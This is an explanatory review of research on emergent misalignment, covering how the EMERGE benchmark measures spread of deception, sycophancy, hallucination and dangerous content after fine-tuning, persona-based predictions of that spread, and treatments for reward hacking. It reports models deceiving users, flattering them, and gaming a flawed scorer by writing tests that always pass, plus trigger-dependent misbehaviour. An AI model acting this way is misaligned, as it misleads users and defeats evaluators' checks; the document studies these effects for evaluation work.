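A rise from 10% to 40% and a rise from 70% to 80% both give a shift of .33, because each covers a third of the remaining distance to 100%. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so a small rise in its rate can give a large shift. The deception rate of Gemma-4-31B rose by only 12 percentage points on average, but its shift was .425. Readers need the difference in percentage points to know how many more bad answers users would see.

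For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers. If the test questions provoked bad answers, or if any training on these subjects caused them, these matched controls would have shifted too. The average shift across all the controls, including a less closely matched one for insecure code, was −.023, compared with .233 for the models trained on bad answers. This is strong evidence that the bad answers caused most of the change.

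A model that has forgotten a fact may give a false answer without having become less honest. EMERGE therefore includes three ability tests (science questions, school mathematics and following instructions) and flags a model that loses more than five percentage points on them while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift of the eight models but also lost 6.7 points, so lost ability may explain part of its shift.

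The benchmark scores refusals differently depending on the behaviour being tested. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is the right answer, so it counts towards the total as a good one. When a model refuses a factual question, the judge has nothing to compare with the correct answer, so the benchmark excludes the refusal from the total.

### Which subjects the benchmark can separate

The removal step requires a subject for every item, so GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 categories, such as health, law, science or "other", and the researchers reviewed all the labels by hand. One training example on a subject is enough to remove every test item on that subject. After removal, 98.4% of the test items remained for insecure code, and about half remained for three datasets that cover many subjects.

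"Other" is an exception because the rule never removes it. Every item on abusive content, anti-human sentiment and discrimination has this label, as do 1,475 of the 4,681 examples in a training dataset of "evil" answers. Requests for insults, for example, belong under "other", so they could appear in both the training data and the test. For that dataset, some of the apparent spread to abusive content could therefore be behaviour the model learned directly.

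Subject and behaviour also overlap. Of the 400 CBRN items, 351 are about science, so a model fine-tuned on incorrect science answers has only 49 left after science items are excluded. The benchmark requires at least 100, so it omits CBRN from that model's average. It therefore doesn't show whether training on incorrect science answers affects how a model answers weapons questions.

EMERGE reports its main results by behaviour and uses subjects mainly to decide which items to exclude. It therefore measures how many kinds of misbehaviour appear outside the training domain, but not whether deception, for example, is more common in answers to legal questions than to medical ones. An evaluator would need that comparison to draw a boundary between subjects.

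### Models with the same rate and different behaviour

The table shows average shifts over the 13 datasets for five of the models. The first column is the average across all behaviours, including those not shown.

| Model | Average | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | .565 | .641 | .730 | .438 | .643 |
| Qwen3-8B | .236 | .408 | .320 | .223 | .172 |
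| Gemma-3-12B | .220 | .587 | .200 | .116 | .083 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .079 | .425 | .001 | .011 | .032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .001 | .005 | .003 | .000 | .000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B have similar average shifts, but Gemma-3-12B shifted more towards deception and less towards the other three behaviours. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, although its shift for deception is larger than Qwen3-8B's.

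Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tunes the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues. The rate on these questions correlated well with the average shift (rank correlation .84) but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with matching rates, the behaviour that differed most typically differed by .28, about four times what sampling error would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but their shift for discrimination averaged .18.

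Extending the set from eight questions to 56 reduced the unexplained variation in the behaviour profiles only slightly, from 40.5% to 35.8%. The additional questions still feed into one broad score, so they can't show which behaviour is responsible for it.

Tests of the same behaviour can give very different results. EMERGE's sycophancy items come from three sources. The average shift was .248 on questions where a model could tailor its political answers to the user, .125 on questions where the user asserted something false, and .005 when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" An evaluator who tested only the last kind would conclude that sycophancy hadn't spread.

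### How many behaviours the benchmark measures

If all eight behaviours always rose and fell together, measuring one would be enough. Domingues and colleagues use a measure called *effective dimensionality* to estimate how closely the behaviours move together. For each fine-tune, they subtracted the average for its training dataset from the eight shifts, then looked for patterns in what remained. One pattern, in which all eight behaviours move in the same direction, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The next two accounted for 9.8% and 4.1%.

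effective dimensionality = 1 / (the sum of the squared shares)

The measure would be 8 if eight patterns had equal shares and 1 if there were only one pattern. The squared shares add up to about .61, and the reciprocal of that sum is 1.63. When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels, the average was 7.38. The eight behaviours are therefore far from independent measurements. Deception dominates the second pattern and CBRN the third, so an evaluator would lose most by leaving out these two behaviours.

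The figure of 1.63 indicates that a model susceptible to one behaviour tends to be susceptible to the others. It does not show that there are only one or two kinds of emergent misalignment, because subtracting each dataset's average removes the differences between datasets in which behaviours they affect. Only the differences between the eight models after the same training remain. One of these models shifted much more than the rest and another hardly moved, so a strong common pattern is unsurprising. To find out how many kinds of misalignment training can produce, researchers would have to analyse the differences between datasets.

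### What the error margins leave out

The published 95% interval for Gemma-3-12B's average shift, .213 to .225, is narrow because it accounts only for the choice of test items. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on each dataset, with one random seed, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. They acknowledge this and describe the intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Adding test items would narrow the interval further but give no information about how much runs vary.

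The ranking of the models is better supported. It hardly changed when the researchers tried 15 combinations of scoring thresholds, and both judges put the eight models in the same order. But rankings from different training datasets had an average correlation of .80, and only .33 for mathematics and medicine, so a model that resists one kind of bad training may be less resistant to another.

The judges are the weakest part of the evidence on deception. They agreed well with each other overall (.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with a human annotator on deception was only .44 and .36. Those two figures are rough because they come from small samples and a single annotator. Deception most often separated fine-tunes with matching rates, accounting for 63% of the largest differences above .20. Some of those differences may come from how the judges label deception,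 since two judges could easily label it the same way.

A result of no change also needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behaviour or dataset. The model may be robust, or the training method may have had little effect on it. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In this model, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

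### Predicting the spread before testing

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to predict, before fine-tuning, how far a behaviour will spread when a model is trained under a given system prompt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The paper proposes that a model's *default persona*, the helpful assistant it behaves as without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under all other instructions. If so, training under a prompt that leaves the default persona mostly in place would change behaviour everywhere, while training under a prompt that produces a very different character would have a more local effect.

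They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours under 15 system prompts, which makes 120 fine-tunes. One behaviour was mentioning goblins. Another was confirming a user's wrong solution, which is close to the behaviour in the running example. They then tested each fine-tune under its own prompt and the others, and calculated:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

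For example, in a later experiment Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under others, which gives a narrowness of 16.6 points. (A behaviour that the model had hardly learned would also have low narrowness, so the number means little without the rates.)

To predict how narrowly a behaviour would spread, the researchers ran each original model on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and averaged its internal activity for that prompt. They then measured how far each average was from the average with no system prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the spread tended to be. The correlation averaged .72 for Qwen3-4B and .59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation for Qwen and a third for Llama.

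Correlations like these are useful for choosing between two training prompts, but an evaluator can't use them to predict that a behaviour will appear in, say, 30% of answers under a new prompt. Zhao and colleagues make the same point, and add that the strength of the relationship varied between datasets.

Experiments that changed the distance support the theory more strongly than the correlations alone. The researchers trained a model to answer web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt the way it would by default, then taught it reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) under the same prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, so the reward hacking spread almost completely. Sycophancy also spread more widely in a model that had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4. A developer who has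 measured how far one behaviour spread should therefore measure again after further training.

These experiments only measure spread between system prompts. They don't compare subjects, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to contexts that a user sets up during a conversation. The results give evaluators a reason to test with several system prompts, some close to the default and some far from it.

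### When one internal cause affects every subject

Nadaf looked for a common cause of misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in the model's internal activity reflects who is supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, and extracted a small set of directions in the model's activity for each.

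The four sets overlapped by .51 on average, whereas random sets would overlap by less than .001. All six pairs of subjects overlapped about equally, from .48 to .55, so code was roughly as close to medicine as finance was. A similarity table based on subject, with values like the .8 and .1 in the running example, would not have predicted this.

Nadaf then tested whether these directions cause the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, while blocking random directions gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In this model, at least, one shared structure seems to drive much of the misbehaviour.

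If a reckless persona causes misaligned answers in both medicine and Python, the second result adds little to the first, just as when two categories share a question template. This weakens the case for choosing test categories by subject. The evaluator would learn more by changing whatever turns the persona on or off, such as the system prompt or the apparent purpose of a request.

How often a behaviour appears still depends to some extent on the subject and the question. Nadaf's misaligned model gave at least one bad answer on 58 of 83 test prompts, and on some of them nearly half its answers were bad. A shared cause can therefore make a behaviour possible everywhere, even though its rate varies greatly between prompts.

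The spread may not be symmetrical either. Training on bad financial advice raised Nadaf's measure of misalignment on medical questions by 51 units, while training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. The two sets of questions differ, so these increases aren't strictly comparable. But if the asymmetry is real, a table with a single similarity score for each pair of subjects can't represent it.

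### Spreading the bad data over more subjects

The experiment with an invented family tree did not settle whether examples from distant categories make a property spread further. Nadaf ran a similar test on real subjects, holding the total amount of bad data fixed. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from all four subjects together. For comparison, Nadaf also trained four separate versions, each on one subject's share of the data, and added their changes together without further training.

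The main measure was the increase in the log probability the model gave to a set of misaligned answers. This increase was 128.2 for the model trained on the mixture and 115.6 for the combined versions. Training on harmless data from four subjects produced an increase of 115.2, so most of the effect did not come from the bad advice. Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects increases misalignment, and that a developer can't rely on variety to dilute it.

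The evidence for an increase is weak. The extra 12.6 was well below the size that Nadaf had set in advance as important. When the measure also accounted for the probability the model gave to *good* answers, the advantage over the combined versions reversed, although the advantage over harmless data remained. Among judged answers, 26.9% were misaligned for the mixture, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = .15). One pair of subjects, code and finance, reached 41.0%. The results give no sign that variety weakens the effect, which matters more to a developer, but they come from one model.

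### Claims that a behaviour has gone

Developers also make the opposite claim, that a treatment has broadly removed or prevented a behaviour. Evidence for this claim has to cover just as wide a range, and evaluators can be misled in more ways.

Zhao and colleagues developed a training penalty to reduce reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed scoring program, which the model could exploit by writing its own test function that always passed. After ordinary training, it did this in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, including 54% under a prompt that forbade it. The penalty applies whenever the model's answers under the default prompt drift from those of the original model. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming.

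Only two of those four prompts were new to the treated model. It had trained on the problems under one of the others, and the penalty applied directly to the default prompt. One of the new prompts asked for a helpful assistant, which is presumably close to the default, and the other told the model not to cheat. Even if the two were a random sample, the absence of the behaviour under both would be consistent with it appearing under up to 78% of prompts. The test also used only one type of task and one way of cheating. The results are good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from learning this trick, but they provide little evidence about other tricks or tasks outside programming.

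With the persona directions blocked, the model gave no misaligned answers on any of Nadaf's 83 prompts. But it had given none on 25 of them even without the blocking, so only 58 could show an improvement. The blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and Nadaf can't rule out that it had lost the ability to represent a bad character at all.

Blocking the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, removed about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the directions out of the finished model's weights, but adding them back restored the misbehaviour as easily as before, and a prompt that invited misbehaviour also raised measured misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite a similar result from Dubiński and others, whose treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a particular trigger.

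A test of whether a treatment removed a behaviour should start with categories where the behaviour was common before the treatment, and report the rate in each one before and after. It should also include the system prompts and contexts most likely to bring the behaviour back. Adding chemistry and poetry to a list of ordinary questions wouldn't reveal a behaviour that depends on a trigger none of the questions contain, even though it would make the test look broader.
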